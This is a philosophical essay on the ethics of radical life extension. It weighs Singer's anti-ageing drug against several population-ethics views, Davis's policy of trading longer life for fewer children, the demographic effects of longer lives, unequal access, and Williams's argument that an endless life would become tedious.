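Respondents may not have grasped how much more life the larger worlds contained. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) provides some support for this. It reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how people judge whole populations. Participants preferred populations with more total wellbeing, but they also preferred a higher average, even where this led to strange results. For example, they judged it better to add suffering people to a miserable population if the new members were slightly less miserable than the rest, which raises the average. Participants' preference for the larger total became stronger when they were prompted to reflect.

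So some of the attraction of a high average probably comes from quick judgements that people would revise. If the British respondents had been asked to work out the life-years, more of them might have chosen the larger worlds. But skipping the arithmetic is unlikely to explain the whole result, because it is obvious without multiplying that 32 times as many people, each living three-quarters as long, live more years in total.

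The experiments also count against another explanation, that respondents gave no weight to people who might never exist. Caviola and colleagues found that participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. But in an earlier study they cite, by the economist Spears, only 46% of participants thought a larger population with excellent lives was better than a smaller one with excellent lives. These studies varied wellbeing or income, not lifespan, so they are only indirect evidence about a choice between lives of 75 and 100 years.

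*Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics* found more support for maximising the total. In its experiment, 115 British adults allocated scarce resources that determined the health of two groups and whether those groups existed. The largest share of participants, 39.2%, aimed for the highest total health, while 98.7% were willing to give up some overall health to help the worst off. Each participant made about 44 decisions, which may have encouraged more calculation than a single choice between two worlds.

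### Singer's life-extension drug

In the early 1990s the philosopher Peter Singer, a utilitarian, asked whether scientists should develop a drug that doubled the human lifespan. Russell Blackford, a philosopher who disagrees with him, describes the scenario in an article for IEET (2009). The drug has no effect in youth, but from middle age it slows ageing so much that people live to about 150 instead of 75. In the added years they are as healthy as people in their sixties or seventies are today. Those years are well worth living but slightly less happy than the earlier ones, partly because life may lose some of its freshness. Resources are limited, so a society with the drug must halve its births.

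Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* assumes that happiness is 5 out of 10 for the first 75 years of life and 4 for the next 75. Over 150 years, each place in the population goes either to two people in succession, who live 75 years each, or to one person who takes a life-extending drug.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| People who fill one place over 150 years | 2 | 1 |
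| Happiness in each whole life | 375 | 675 |
| Total happiness over 150 years | 750 | 675 |
| Average happiness at any moment | 5 | 4.5 |

Everyone in the society with the drug has a better life than anyone in the society without it, but the total is lower. Singer thought the total should decide, and he concluded that "we should recommend against any further development of the anti-aging drug" (quoted in *Double your life span*, 2007).

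That conclusion depends on Singer's assumption that happiness declines slightly after the age of 75. If it stayed at 5, the two totals would be equal, and if it rose to 5.1, the society with the drug would have the higher total. Walker (2007), in *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, argues that it might well rise, citing research that people are on average happiest in their later years. He also expects the happiest people to be the most likely to take the drug. A woman who scored 6 in her first 75 years could lose a point and still be as happy as the average newcomer who would have replaced her. We cannot tell from studies of people in their seventies how anyone would feel at 130, but Singer's assumption is just as speculative.

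Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, reject a different assumption, that there would be fewer births. They argue that slower ageing would give more and better years to the same number of people. In that case each person would gain 300 units of happiness at nobody's expense, and the total would favour the drug as well. (How far longer lives would require limits on births is a separate question.)

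Blackford accepts all of Singer's assumptions and still wants the drug. He argues that a benevolent person wants whoever comes into existence to have a good life, and does not try to produce as much happiness as possible. *Bailey on life extension debate* (Blackford, 2010) gives one of his examples, as summarised by the journalist Ronald Bailey. A kindly god can create either a world of 1 billion happy people, at 6 out of 10, or a world of 6 billion fairly miserable people, at 1.5. The miserable world has the larger total, 9 billion units to 6 billion, but Blackford thinks a benevolent god would not choose it.

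The example is a good reason to doubt that only totals matter, but a weaker reason to favour the drug. People who live 75 years at a happiness of 5 are not miserable, so one can reject the world of 6 billion and still prefer two ordinary lives to one long one. Blackford's principle also needs a limit. If all that mattered was how well each life went, a world with a single supremely fortunate person would be better than one with billions of people who were almost as fortunate. He believes that many values underlie morality, and one of them could provide the limit, but he would then have to weigh the number of people after all.

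Singer later became more sympathetic to life extension. In a newspaper article, *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1000 Years* (2012), he gives a reason to prefer fewer people with longer lives, because only people who have been born can know what death takes from them. This is not a strong reason by itself, since a man who dies in his sleep does not know what he is missing either, and his death may still be bad for him. Singer also called anti-ageing research a better bet than some areas of medicine with far more funding. He thought the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey might well be wrong about what was possible, but that even a small chance of success would justify the money.

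### How theories of population ethics rank the options

Much of the disagreement over Singer's drug comes from different views about whose wellbeing counts and how to combine it. The table applies five views to the drug and to two of the choices in the British survey. It assumes that every year in the survey's worlds is equally good and that no individual exists in more than one of them.

| View | Singer's drug | 100 years for 2 million or 75 for 64 million | 200 years for 2 million or 150 for 8 million |
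|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view | Develop it | Neither is better | Neither is better |
| Total view | Do not develop it | 75 for 64 million | 150 for 8 million |
| Highest average per life | Develop it | 100 for 2 million | 200 for 2 million |
| Highest average at any moment | Do not develop it | Equally good | Equally good |
| Priority to the worse off | Do not develop it | 75 for 64 million | 150 for 8 million |
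| Majority in the survey | Not asked | 100 for 2 million | 150 for 8 million |

None of the five views matches both majorities.

The person-affecting view supports the drug because people alive now would gain decades, while those who are never born lose nothing. It does not rank two worlds with entirely different inhabitants, but if the same 2 million people existed in both, it would favour the longer lives.

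This view can also rank worlds in a circle, as an example in Lewis's *How much life does a man need?* shows (names added). In the first world, Ann has a wellbeing of 2 and Ben has 1. In the second, Ben has 2 and Cara has 1. In the third, Cara has 2 and Ann has 1. If we compare two worlds at a time and consider only the person who exists in both, the second is better than the first, the third is better than the second, and the first is better than the third. Bostrom's version avoids the circle by counting only people who exist now, so that the same people count in every comparison, but it gives no weight to anyone born later.

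On a priority view, or prioritarianism, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Gregory Lewis applies this to whole lives. If *f* is a person's lifetime wellbeing, the value of a world is the sum over everybody who ever lives in it:

*V* = Σ *G*(*f*)

The function *G* always rises but gets less steep, so each extra unit of wellbeing adds less value than the one before. Suppose that *G* is the square root and that a good year is worth one unit. Giving 80 more good years to someone who has already had 80 then adds √160 − √80, or about 3.7. Giving those 80 years to a new person adds √80, or about 8.9, which is more than twice as much. If the total number of good years is fixed, then on this view it does more good to share them among more people.

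Giving priority to people who do not exist may seem odd, because nobody is badly off by never being born. Lewis replies that the formula does not require anyone to be badly off, since a new life adds a larger amount to the sum. Lewis also argues that never existing is worse for someone than a good life, because a guardian angel who cared only about that person would choose the life. Many philosophers reject this second argument because they think only someone who exists can have any level of wellbeing.

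The priority view's implications also depend on whether it compares people's present conditions or their whole lives. If help should go first to whoever is worst off today, frail old people would often come first and a rejuvenating drug would be an excellent use of money. Lewis prefers to compare whole lives because otherwise, he says, a frail person of 120 might have a stronger claim to scarce treatment than a child of ten who had been healthy until then.

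### Why the best lifespan might be shorter than ours

If a new life of 80 years is better than 80 more years for an old person, two lives of 40 should apparently be better than one of 80, and four of 20 better still. Lewis calls this "Logan's sprint", after the novel and film *Logan's Run*, and agrees that it would be absurd to end with billions of lives that each lasted microseconds. He avoids this conclusion by treating childhood as partly an investment. Adults can fall in love, raise children and appreciate art in ways that small children cannot, so a society that kept replacing people before they grew up would make the investment but lose the return.

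The total view gives an exact condition for the best lifespan. Suppose there are *Y* life-years to share out, everybody lives for *T* years, and *w*(*t*) is a person's wellbeing at age *t*. There is room for *Y*/*T* people, so total wellbeing is

(*Y*/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *w*(*t*) d*t*

Total wellbeing is *Y* multiplied by the average wellbeing of a year in each person's life. A longer life therefore increases the total as long as the next year would be better than the average of the years before it.

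If each of a person's first 20 years is worth 3, each of the next 40 is worth 6, and every later year is worth 4, her average value per year peaks at 5 when she is 60. Each later year lowers the average, so by this measure the best lifespan is 60 years, even though she would enjoy every year after that. If the later years were worth 5.5 each, they would keep raising the average, and there would be no best lifespan. As with Singer's drug, the result depends on how the later years compare with the earlier ones.

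Lewis expects later years to add less, since people tend to do what matters most to them first. He admits that if later years added as much as earlier ones, or more, the best lifespan would be much longer and possibly unlimited.

Strong priority for the worse off makes the problem harder for Lewis. With the square root as *G*, one life of 60 years in the same example has a value of √300, or 17.3. Three lives of 20 years have a total value of 3 × √60, or 23.2, so the calculation again favours more short lives (Logan's sprint). To avoid this, Lewis needs either weaker priority or a childhood that is worth much less by itself.

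To estimate the best lifespan, he imagines a lottery before birth in which the losers never exist. If the choice were between one life of 700 years and ten lives of 70, he thinks ten people who did not know which of them would exist would choose a certain 70 years over a one-in-ten chance of 700. He would himself prefer a one-in-three chance of 60 years to a certain 20, but a certain 60 to a three-in-four chance of 80. He therefore suggests that lives of 50 to 60 years, with a third more people to enjoy them, would be better than what we have now. On this view, medicine for older people should aim for comfort rather than longer life, and governments might even spend some of the health budget promoting smoking, drinking and fatty food.

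The lottery is a weak guide, as Lewis partly concedes. People who imagine it already have a life and dread losing it, but the losers in this lottery would never have had a life to lose. The recommendations also conflict sharply with what people want. The median American hopes to reach 90, so an ideal of 60 would deny that person 30 years. One could accept this loss in order to be fair to people who might exist, or take it as a sign that at least one of the premises is wrong.

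### Whether extra years improve a full life

The philosopher Douglas MacLean also opposes spending money to lengthen lives that are already long, but his argument does not rely on adding up wellbeing. In *Longevity* (2024), he agrees that most people want to go on living and often have good reasons to, even in old age. He denies that satisfying this wish usually makes their lives better as a whole.

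If Uncle Joe and Aunt Tillie both had full and happy lives, he argues, the fact that Tillie lived six years longer does not make her life any better. Another weekend at the beach is pleasant but adds nothing to the value of a life, just as a toothache 20 years ago takes nothing away. He makes an exception for a late achievement that shows something new, such as the flower paintings Édouard Manet produced as he was dying. Another self-portrait, by contrast, would not have made Rembrandt a greater painter.

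MacLean then compares two worlds with equal and constant populations. Everybody lives to 80 in World A and to 100 in World B, with the same pattern of health and decline before death. Over 500 years both worlds contain the same number of life-years, but five people live in World A for every four in World B. He sees no reason to think that dividing the same amount of life among fewer people is an improvement. If anything, he prefers World A, because its extra young people and immigrants would bring new ideas, much as compulsory retirement lets universities hire younger staff.

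John Broome, another philosopher, disagrees about whether it matters how years are divided into lives. He points out that we think it better to save a baby than to let her die and have her parents replace her with another. MacLean would also save the baby, but because of her potential and her parents' love for her, and these reasons do not show that one long life is generally better than two shorter ones. Broome himself doubts that giving a 100-year-old another century would be better than creating a new person who lives for 100 years.

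MacLean's examples are not enough to support his conclusion. Six years may make no difference to our judgement of Aunt Tillie, but many small differences can add up to a large one. He accepts that it matters whether a gifted teacher works for forty years or for five, although no single year would change our view of her career. The same could be true of 20 extra years of life, and even more so of 200.

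People's standards for a full life also change with how long they live. American life expectancy has risen by more than 30 years since 1900, and few people would now call that gain worthless. MacLean replies that we can choose whether to change our standards again, and that we have no reason to as long as we are content with about 80 years. But if people in World B planned for 100 years and came to rely on living that long, dying at 80 would interrupt plans that nobody in World A would have made.

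### Saving a life and delaying a death

The bioethicist John Harris goes much further in favour of long life. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports his argument that saving a life is only delaying a death, so if we have a duty to save lives, we have an equal duty to keep delaying death, even indefinitely. If the world became overpopulated, Harris suggests, it might be better to limit births than to limit how long people live.

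The first step of the argument is correct, since doctors can only delay death. Rescuing a 30-year-old swimmer might give her another 50 years, and so might giving a drug to a healthy 80-year-old woman. It does not follow that every delay matters equally. Chappell argues in *Against “Saving Lives”* that a longer extension of life is normally a greater benefit than a shorter one, so we should compare how much each person gains instead of treating every rescue alike. Someone who thinks an 80-year-old has already had most of what makes life valuable could accept all this and still save the swimmer first.

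Harris also needs a reason to prefer 50 more years for a living person to 50 years for a new one. He can draw one from his view that the value of a life depends on how much the person values living. The woman of 80 has a wish to go on living that a person who does not exist cannot have. This view also limits the duty to extend life, because Harris thinks frustrating a wish to die is as bad as frustrating a wish to live. He has also defended giving priority, when resources are scarce, to people who have not yet had a "fair innings" of about 70 years. The duty he proposes to extend life indefinitely therefore applies to people who want more life, and mainly where helping them does not deprive the young.

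*Public preferences for saving lives versus life-years* (Parra-Mujica, Roope and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how people balance lives against years when everyone concerned already exists. According to the researchers' summary, Gavi's *Would you save more lives or more years of life?*, more than 14,000 people in 12 countries were asked whether a life-saving vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic should go to a 55-year-old with about 30 years left or to one or more 75-year-olds with about ten years left each.

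About two-thirds of respondents chose to save one 55-year-old over one 75-year-old. On average across the countries, they valued saving one 55-year-old as much as saving about two and a half 75-year-olds. The figure would have been three if they had cared only about life-years, and one if they had valued all lives equally. They answered as if each life saved counted for its remaining years (30 at age 55 and 10 at age 75) plus a bonus of about 3.3 years, since 33.3 divided by 13.3 is 2.5.

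This result does not fit whole-life priority for the worse off either. If respondents had maximised life-years and also given extra weight to whoever had lived less, the figure would have been above three. Yet Savulescu describes a British survey about ventilators in which people strongly preferred to save the younger of two patients who would live equally long afterwards.

Employment also affected the answers in the 12 countries. When both people had the same employment status, respondents valued one 55-year-old as much as just over two 75-year-olds. If only the younger person worked, the figure rose above three, and if only the older person worked, many respondents chose to save the older one. Some of the apparent concern for years of life therefore reflected views about who contributes to society or who deserves help.

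## Longer life on condition of having fewer children

If people lived for centuries, a world with limited room could take in few newcomers. Harris would rather limit births than lifespans. The philosopher John Davis proposed a way to do this in *New Methuselahs*, his 2018 book on the ethics of life extension, which is to give people the treatment on condition that they limit how many children they have. How strict that limit would need to be depends on how much the population would grow if people lived longer.

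### Births, lifespans and numbers

In a stable population, the number of people equals yearly births times life expectancy. Women now have about 130 million babies a year. If births stayed at that level and life expectancy rose to 1,400 years, the population would eventually level off at 182 billion. To hold it at 10 billion, births would have to fall to about 7 million a year, a cut of roughly 95%.

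The crowding would build up slowly. The population would grow from about 8 billion today to about 20 billion after a century, and would take 970 years to get halfway to its final level. The limit also restricts parenthood less than a 95% cut suggests. In a stable population, couples have about two children on average however long they live, because births have to replace deaths. But if the population were stable at 10 billion, the average woman would have a child only once every 700 years, and medicine would have to keep her fertile in the meantime.

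A low enough limit on the number of children per woman would cap the population even if nobody ever died, regardless of when women had their children. If women had one child each, each generation would be half the size of the last. A starting generation of 1 billion would have 500 million children and 250 million grandchildren, and the total would never pass 2 billion. More generally, if each generation is *r* times the size of the one before, and *r* is below 1, a starting generation of *N* people grows to at most *N*/(1 − *r*).

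| Children per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last | Largest possible total if nobody died |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One quarter | 1.33 times the starting generation |
| 1 | One half | 2 times |
| 1.5 | Three quarters | 4 times |
| 2 | Equal | No limit |

The world's population would grow by less than these multiples, since many people alive today have already had all their children.

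### Population models

Supporters of life extension often say that fertility affects population growth far more than longevity does. Max More, in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, points out that living longer after having children does not change a population's exponential growth rate. IEET's *Longevity = Overpopulation* gives the example of a population that starts with 1,000 people and in which women give birth at 20. If each woman has two children and nobody ever dies, the population grows by 1,000 every 20 years and reaches 26,000 after 500 years. If each woman has 2.5 children and everyone lives to 80, births grow by a quarter every 20 years and the population reaches at least 780,000 in the same time.

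The example shows that fertility matters more in the long run, but longer lives could still be harmful, since a population that grew 26-fold from 8 billion would pass 200 billion. Over a few decades, longer lives can matter more than births. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline*, a 2025 study, projects populations to 2050 and finds at least 28 countries and territories that would shrink less with longer lives than with higher fertility. Bulgaria would have 6.3 million people if its death rates fell to Japan's, and 5.9 million if its fertility rose at once to replacement level.

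Davis made his own projections with the demographer Shahin Davoudpour. In ORBITER's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, he describes a billion people who live to 150 on average and have 1.5 children per woman. He says they would triple within 125 years and then stay at 3 billion indefinitely. The tripling is plausible. If the billion are all newborns at the start and generations are 25 years apart, six generations would be alive after 125 years, totalling 3.3 billion people. But the population could not stay at that level, because each generation is smaller than the one before and everybody eventually dies. On the same assumptions, it would be back below 1 billion within 250 years.

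Davis also warns that with three children per woman the population would never stop growing, but that is also true if people live to 80. Keeping growth to no more than a third would require limiting births to an average of half a child per woman, which agrees with the table.

*Life Extension and Overpopulation* (Davis, 2023) presents a revised model that includes deaths from causes other than ageing. In this model, lives of 120 years would not add much to the population at the fertility rates of rich countries, but lives of 1,000 years could cause severe overpopulation even at very low fertility. The overpopulation objection is therefore much stronger against ending ageing than against the treatment that most Americans turned down in 2013.

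Some writers expect longer lives to reduce the population. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* notes that South Korea, Italy and Japan have very long lives and shrinking populations, and that when fewer children died of malaria, birth rates fell by more than deaths. However, birth rates probably fell because parents expected more of their children to survive. A treatment that let 80-year-olds live to 160 would not change that expectation.

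*Consequences of increased longevity on wealth, fertility, and population growth* (Bogojević, Balaž and Karapandža, 2008) presents a model in which money limits both births and lifespans. People's wealth grows by a fixed factor each generation. They have children only if each child can inherit at least as much as the parents did, and they buy another adult lifetime whenever they can afford one.

In one version of the model, wealth grows by half in each generation and an extra lifetime costs 3 units. A woman who starts with 8 units ends up with 12, pays 3 and begins her next life with 9, so she can keep buying lifetimes for ever. A woman who starts with 5 can buy four extra lifetimes before she has too little left for another. The people who live for ever have no children, and the number of mortals roughly halves in each generation, so the population does not explode. But the model cannot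 show that people would accept this bargain, because it assumes that anybody who can afford another lifetime will buy it "no matter what".

### Davis's Forced Choice

Under Davis's policy, which he calls Forced Choice, people may extend their lives or have as many children as they wish, but not both. Governments could instead let people do both, which he calls Free Choice, or ban life-extension treatment altogether.

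According to Nicholas Agar's review, *New Methuselahs* divides people into three groups. Haves can afford life extension and take it, Will-nots can afford it but decline, and Have-nots cannot get it. Free Choice is best for Haves who want large families, but Will-nots and Have-nots would suffer from the crowding without gaining any years. A ban on life extension would protect them but deprive the Haves of extra decades or centuries. Under Forced Choice nobody suffers severe crowding, and only Haves who want both a long life and a large family lose out.

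Davis defends the policy with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows the state to restrict people's liberty to prevent harm to others. A woman who wants both life extension and unlimited children might reply that the policy harms her too, by denying her what she most wants. Davis answers that if every frustrated wish counted as a harm, the state could not ban drunk driving. He also suggests that her right to life may cover only a normal lifespan, in which case she has no right to both. But a ban on life extension would not violate such a limited right to life either, so Davis has to rely on her right to liberty to oppose a ban.

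If these arguments fail, the choice depends on which policy does less harm. In the World Economic Forum's *The ethical implications of living longer*, Davis argues that denying people longer lives would be at least as hard on them as limiting their families. Han and de Magalhães (2026), in *The ethics case for longevity science*, also prefer limiting births to withholding treatment, and point out that nobody bans cancer drugs to keep the population down. They object that worries about overpopulation put hypothetical people ahead of living ones. This fairly describes Singer's argument against the drug, but Davis worries about crowding that would harm existing people, including those who cannot afford treatment.

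Forced Choice would be hard to run. It would have to count children born before treatment, or a couple could have four children by the age of 40 and then stop ageing. It would also need a government able to enforce it. Davis rejects the objection that radical life extension would be wrong because societies would probably fail to limit births. He has argued elsewhere that a ban on life extension would be just as difficult. That is a good reply to people who want a ban, but not to people who think scientists should not develop the treatment.

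*Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* suggests that a person might refuse treatment out of love, to avoid risking society-wide birth limits. Forced Choice would restrict only the people who took the treatment, so this is a reason to refuse only if the limits might spread to everyone else.

### Guesses about what people want

Davis had favoured Free Choice in an earlier paper, *Life-Extension and the Malthusian Objection*. Reason describes his calculations, which count the life-years in which people would get what they want under each policy. He supposed that 17 people in 100 want very long lives and would gain 500 years each, while the other 83 prefer to live 100 years in a world without the treatment. Allowing the treatment would satisfy people's preferences for 17 × 500 = 8,500 life-years, and banning it would satisfy them for 83 × 100 = 8,300. If only 16 people wanted very long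 lives, the ban would satisfy preferences for more life-years, 8,400 against 8,000.

He then compared Free Choice with Forced Choice, again for 100 people.

| What they would choose | People | Years each | Life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and children | 31 | 500 | 15,500 |
| Treatment without children | 19 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Children without treatment | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |

Davis counts the first row in favour of Free Choice and the other two in favour of Forced Choice, which gives Forced Choice a total of 14,500 life-years. The numbers of people are his guesses, and the result depends almost entirely on them. If one of the 31 were content to have the treatment without children, the two policies would tie at 15,000 life-years, and if two were, Forced Choice would win by 1,000.

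Surveys do not provide better numbers for either calculation. By the first, treatment is better if more than one person in six (about 17%) wants a very long life. Among Donner's American respondents, 42% chose to live indefinitely, but only 8% of Singaporeans surveyed wanted to live more than 120 years. The second calculation would require asking people whether they would still want the treatment if it limited how many children they could have, and none of those surveys asked this.

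The method favours long lives from the start, and better data would not fix this. It counts a person who would gain 500 years five times as much as one who would live 100, which is not neutral when people disagree about how much extra years matter. If each person counted once, Forced Choice would win by 69 to 31.

Davis also argued that crowding would limit itself, because people would stop extending their lives once conditions became bad enough. But one person's decision to die would do almost nothing to relieve the crowding. People might also find their own lives well worth continuing even while they made the world much worse for others.

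Someone who turned down the treatment to have three children might still value a longer life highly, since her choice would show only that she valued the children more. Some Will-nots, however, do not want the extra years even when they would give up nothing to get them. Davis calls refusing the treatment a kind of suicide. Agar objects that a climber who continues up Everest in bad weather accepts a high risk of death without wanting to die. He thinks that people can reasonably prefer a recognisably human life, from infancy to old age, to a much longer one. If he is right about these Will-nots, they do not value life extension in itself, though they may still want to be alive next year.

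### Unequal lifespans

In 2013, about half of Americans thought that treatments to slow ageing would be bad for society. One possible reason is crowding, and another is that the rich might get the treatments first.

Davis agrees that this would be unjust, but he opposes a ban because it would make some people worse off without making anyone better off. There are too few organs for everyone who needs a transplant, but nobody concludes that surgeons should stop transplanting them. He wants governments to subsidise treatment as far as they can afford to. In *New Methuselahs* he expects the Haves to pay somewhat higher taxes to fund this, but Agar doubts that a surcharge on "rejuvenated billionaires" would raise nearly enough if the first treatments were very expensive. Agar also thinks that billionaires who fund longevity research could do more good by helping the poor.

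Unequal access might harm even people whose lives it did not shorten. If a man dies at 80 while his rich neighbours live to 190, he may seem to have lost far more than if everybody died at 90. Davis suggests multiplying the extra years by the chance of getting them, so that a one-in-five chance of another 100 years adds 20 years to what a person loses by dying. He considers this a real harm, but too small to justify a ban, since expensive medicines already have the same effect.

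Masny, in *Healthspan extension, completeness of life and justice*, uses fairness to argue for extending healthy life. He believes that justice requires giving everyone enough opportunity for a complete life, including achievements, loving relationships and contributions to society. Many people with little money have to choose between these goods because they don't have time for them all. For example, a woman might give up a career to have children while she still can. Twenty more healthy and fertile years would let her do one after the other, so Masny thinks society has a duty to offer the treatment to everybody. A strict form of Forced Choice would preserve only part of this benefit, since she could have her child later but might not be allowed a second.

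Blake (2025), in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, argues that a democracy needs citizens who will listen to one another and sometimes accept less than they could get. This is easier when rich and poor people recognise their own lives in each other's. Both have a 30th and a 50th birthday, for instance, and know roughly what those ages mean. If the rich lived to 160 and the poor to 80, a rich person of 50 would have more than 100 years to try another career or marriage, while a poor person of 50 would have about 30. Blake fears that the rich would come to regard the poor as a different kind of creature.

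Blake cites evidence that wealthy people tend to attribute poverty to the supposed failings or biology of the poor. He has no direct evidence that a gap in lifespans would make this worse, and he says his argument is not a decisive reason to condemn life extension.

Han and de Magalhães, whose title suggests the opposite view, also accept that access would probably be unequal at first. They expect prices to fall, as they did for antibiotics and mobile phones, and they want subsidies and regulation to deal with the inequality in the meantime. Blake's argument reveals a weakness in this plan, because the subsidies would depend on the political support of people who already had the treatment and might be losing their concern for everyone else. The plan would work best if governments committed to wide access before the gap in access opened.

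Neither side doubts that the extra years are worth having. Unequal access to life extension would be much less unjust if people did not want it.

### Entrenched power and new ideas

People who never aged might also keep their positions for centuries. Han and de Magalhães reply that elections and term limits can replace leaders without anyone dying. This works for presidents and company directors who obey the rules, but a dictator can abolish term limits, and sometimes he leaves power only when he dies.

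The same worry applies to ideas. The physicist Max Planck thought that new theories succeed partly because their opponents die, and there is some evidence for this in the life sciences. According to MIT News, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist dies, researchers who had never worked with the star publish 8.6% more articles in the star's subfield on average, and these articles are unusually likely to become influential.

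The deaths seem to have given newcomers an opening, but retirement or a move to another field might do the same. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) attributes resistance to new ideas more to established scientists' position and influence than to age alone. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) also reports that older scientists are not notably worse than younger ones at accepting revolutionary ideas.

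In a 2026 study in *Science*, Cui and colleagues examined how scientists' own work changes over their careers. Older scientists produce fewer disruptive ideas, according to the University of Pittsburgh's news service (Pittwire, 2026). Cui and colleagues count a paper as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. They also found that American scientists began to cite older literature after the United States ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994.

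*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) gives good reasons to distrust this measure. A paper can score as disruptive on the basis of only three later papers. By this measure the most disruptive countries are Iraq and Nigeria, where over 56% of articles score above zero, compared with 27% in China, although researchers in all three have careers of similar length. The change after 1994 was also tiny. American references became about 0.3 years older relative to British ones, and the difference was statistically significant in only two years.

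Another study from 2026 followed about 206,000 researchers with careers of more than 40 years. According to China Science Daily (2026), they became less likely to publish highly disruptive papers as their careers went on, but more likely to publish papers that later work did not displace. The chance of publishing such a paper rose from about 1% early in a career to 2.2% after 40 years. The study relies on citation data, and senior scientists attract more citations and funding, which may keep their papers prominent whatever their quality.

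*The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) found that the decline in disruptive papers is steeper for some scientists than for others. Scientists who kept moving into new fields were about as disruptive late in their careers as specialists were at the start of theirs. People with centuries to live would have more time to change fields, though they might not use it. None of these studies can separate the effect of long experience from the effect of an ageing brain, so they are a poor guide to how a scientist would think after 200 years of youth.

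Even if turnover speeds up science, that is a reason to value other people's deaths, or at least their retirement. It gives people a reason to want a shorter life for themselves only if they care more about the progress of ideas than about living to see it.

### The value of newcomers

Reforming institutions would not address the concern that the philosopher Hans Jonas raised in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He argued that a world without death would also have to be almost without births, and so would lose the wonder and surprise that each new generation brings by seeing everything for the first time. Jonas thought experienced people could not replace this, however vigorous they were, because they cannot encounter life for the first time again.

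The bioethicist Leon Kass takes a similar view in his essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits*. He sees the wish to stay young indefinitely as hostile to children, because children will take our places. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes his appeal to "resist the siren song of the conquest of aging and death".

The arithmetic supports part of what Jonas says. In a stable population with a life expectancy of 1,400 years, only about 2% of people would be under 30, compared with more than a third if everyone lived to 80. Most adults would rarely meet a child. But a population of 10 billion would still have 7 million births a year, about twice as many as the United States has today. A society that prized its few newcomers might listen to them more carefully than ours does.

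Han and de Magalhães object that societies exist for the good of their members, so people shouldn't have to die to renew society. This objection is weaker against Jonas than against someone who wants faster economic growth, because a childless world might be worse for the people living in it, including those who chose long life over children but would have liked other people to have some.

Jonas's reasons also do not favour a lifespan of 80 years in particular. People who lived to 160 could still make room for children, though only half as many each year. Someone who shares his love of new beginnings could therefore want to live much longer than people do now, but refuse to live for ever if that meant a world without young people.

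## The Makropulos case: whether an endless life would stay worth living

Jonas worried about what the world would lose if hardly anybody died, but the moral philosopher Bernard Williams (not the biologist who explained ageing) thought endless life would be bad for the person living it. In *The Makropulos Case: Reflections on the Tedium of Immortality* (1973), he argued that anyone who lived long enough would become so bored that they had no reason to go on living.

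His example comes from a 1922 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček turned into an opera. Elina Makropulos is 16 when Emperor Rudolf II orders her father, his physician, to test on her a potion that should give 300 years of youth. She falls into a coma, wakes a week later and runs away with the formula. For three centuries she works as a singer, changing her name but keeping the initials E. M. When the play opens, the potion is about to wear off, and she is trying to recover the formula from the papers of a long-dead lover. By now she cares about almost nothing. She spends a night with a man from the lover's family in exchange for the document, and is indifferent when she learns that his son has killed himself for love of her. She thinks the other characters are fortunate because they could die at any time, yet she admits that dying frightens her. In Williams's telling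 she refuses to take the potion again and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula.

### Williams's argument

Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. People have some desires only on the assumption that they will be alive. A man who expects to live into his nineties may want good meals and a warm house at that age, but these wishes give him no reason to live that long. Other desires, such as the desire to bring up a child or finish a book, do give a reason to stay alive, and Williams called these categorical desires. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, tests whether a desire is categorical by asking whether it could complete the sentence "I want to stay alive so that I can…". Someone who seriously asks whether to go on living needs something to live for, and Williams doubted that a bare wish to stay alive would be enough.

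His argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. Only categorical desires give a person reason to go on living.
2. An endless life is worth wanting for me only if the person living it will be me, and only if it holds out some hope for what I care about now.
3. Over endless time, my character either stays much the same or keeps changing.
4. If it stays the same, only a limited range of projects and experiences can mean anything to me. I will eventually use them up, and permanent boredom will follow.
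5. If it keeps changing, some later person will care about things that mean nothing to me, and I have no reason to want to become that person.
6. Either way, an endless life is not worth wanting.

Williams meant this to hold for everybody, because he thought that what happened to Elina followed simply from her having a human character.

An obvious objection to Williams is that people are often bored now and still find life worth living. Gorman answers it by separating ordinary boredom from the kind Williams had in mind. A viewer who is sick of a television series after four episodes may enjoy it again next week. A coin collector may lose interest in coins for good but take up something else. Elina's boredom covers everything, and it is permanent because she is right that nothing is left for her to care about.

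Gorman also repairs a weak point in step 4. The world contains no fixed number of things to do, so nobody could run out of them in general, but each person can take a real interest in only some of them, depending on her character and what she has already done. She can't avoid this limit by choosing a hobby in order to have a reason to live. Gorman compares interest in such a hobby to a passenger's interest in finding her seat on a plane, which lasts only as long as she wants to reach London.

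### Whether we run out of things to want

The philosopher John Martin Fischer attacked step 4 in a 1994 paper, *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad*. According to a summary by Against Professional Philosophy (2020), he accused Williams of assuming that every pleasure eventually wears out. Some do, such as seeing a famous sight once out of curiosity. But people return to food, sex and music all their lives, and Fischer saw no reason why these pleasures should wear out in an endless life if they were sensibly spaced. Someone who went to a favourite opera every five years would hear it 280 times in 1,400 years, which is not an absurd number. Gorman mentions a report from Larry Temkin that the philosopher Derek Parfit never tired of *The Marriage of Figaro*, though Temkin expects that he himself would find endless life tedious.

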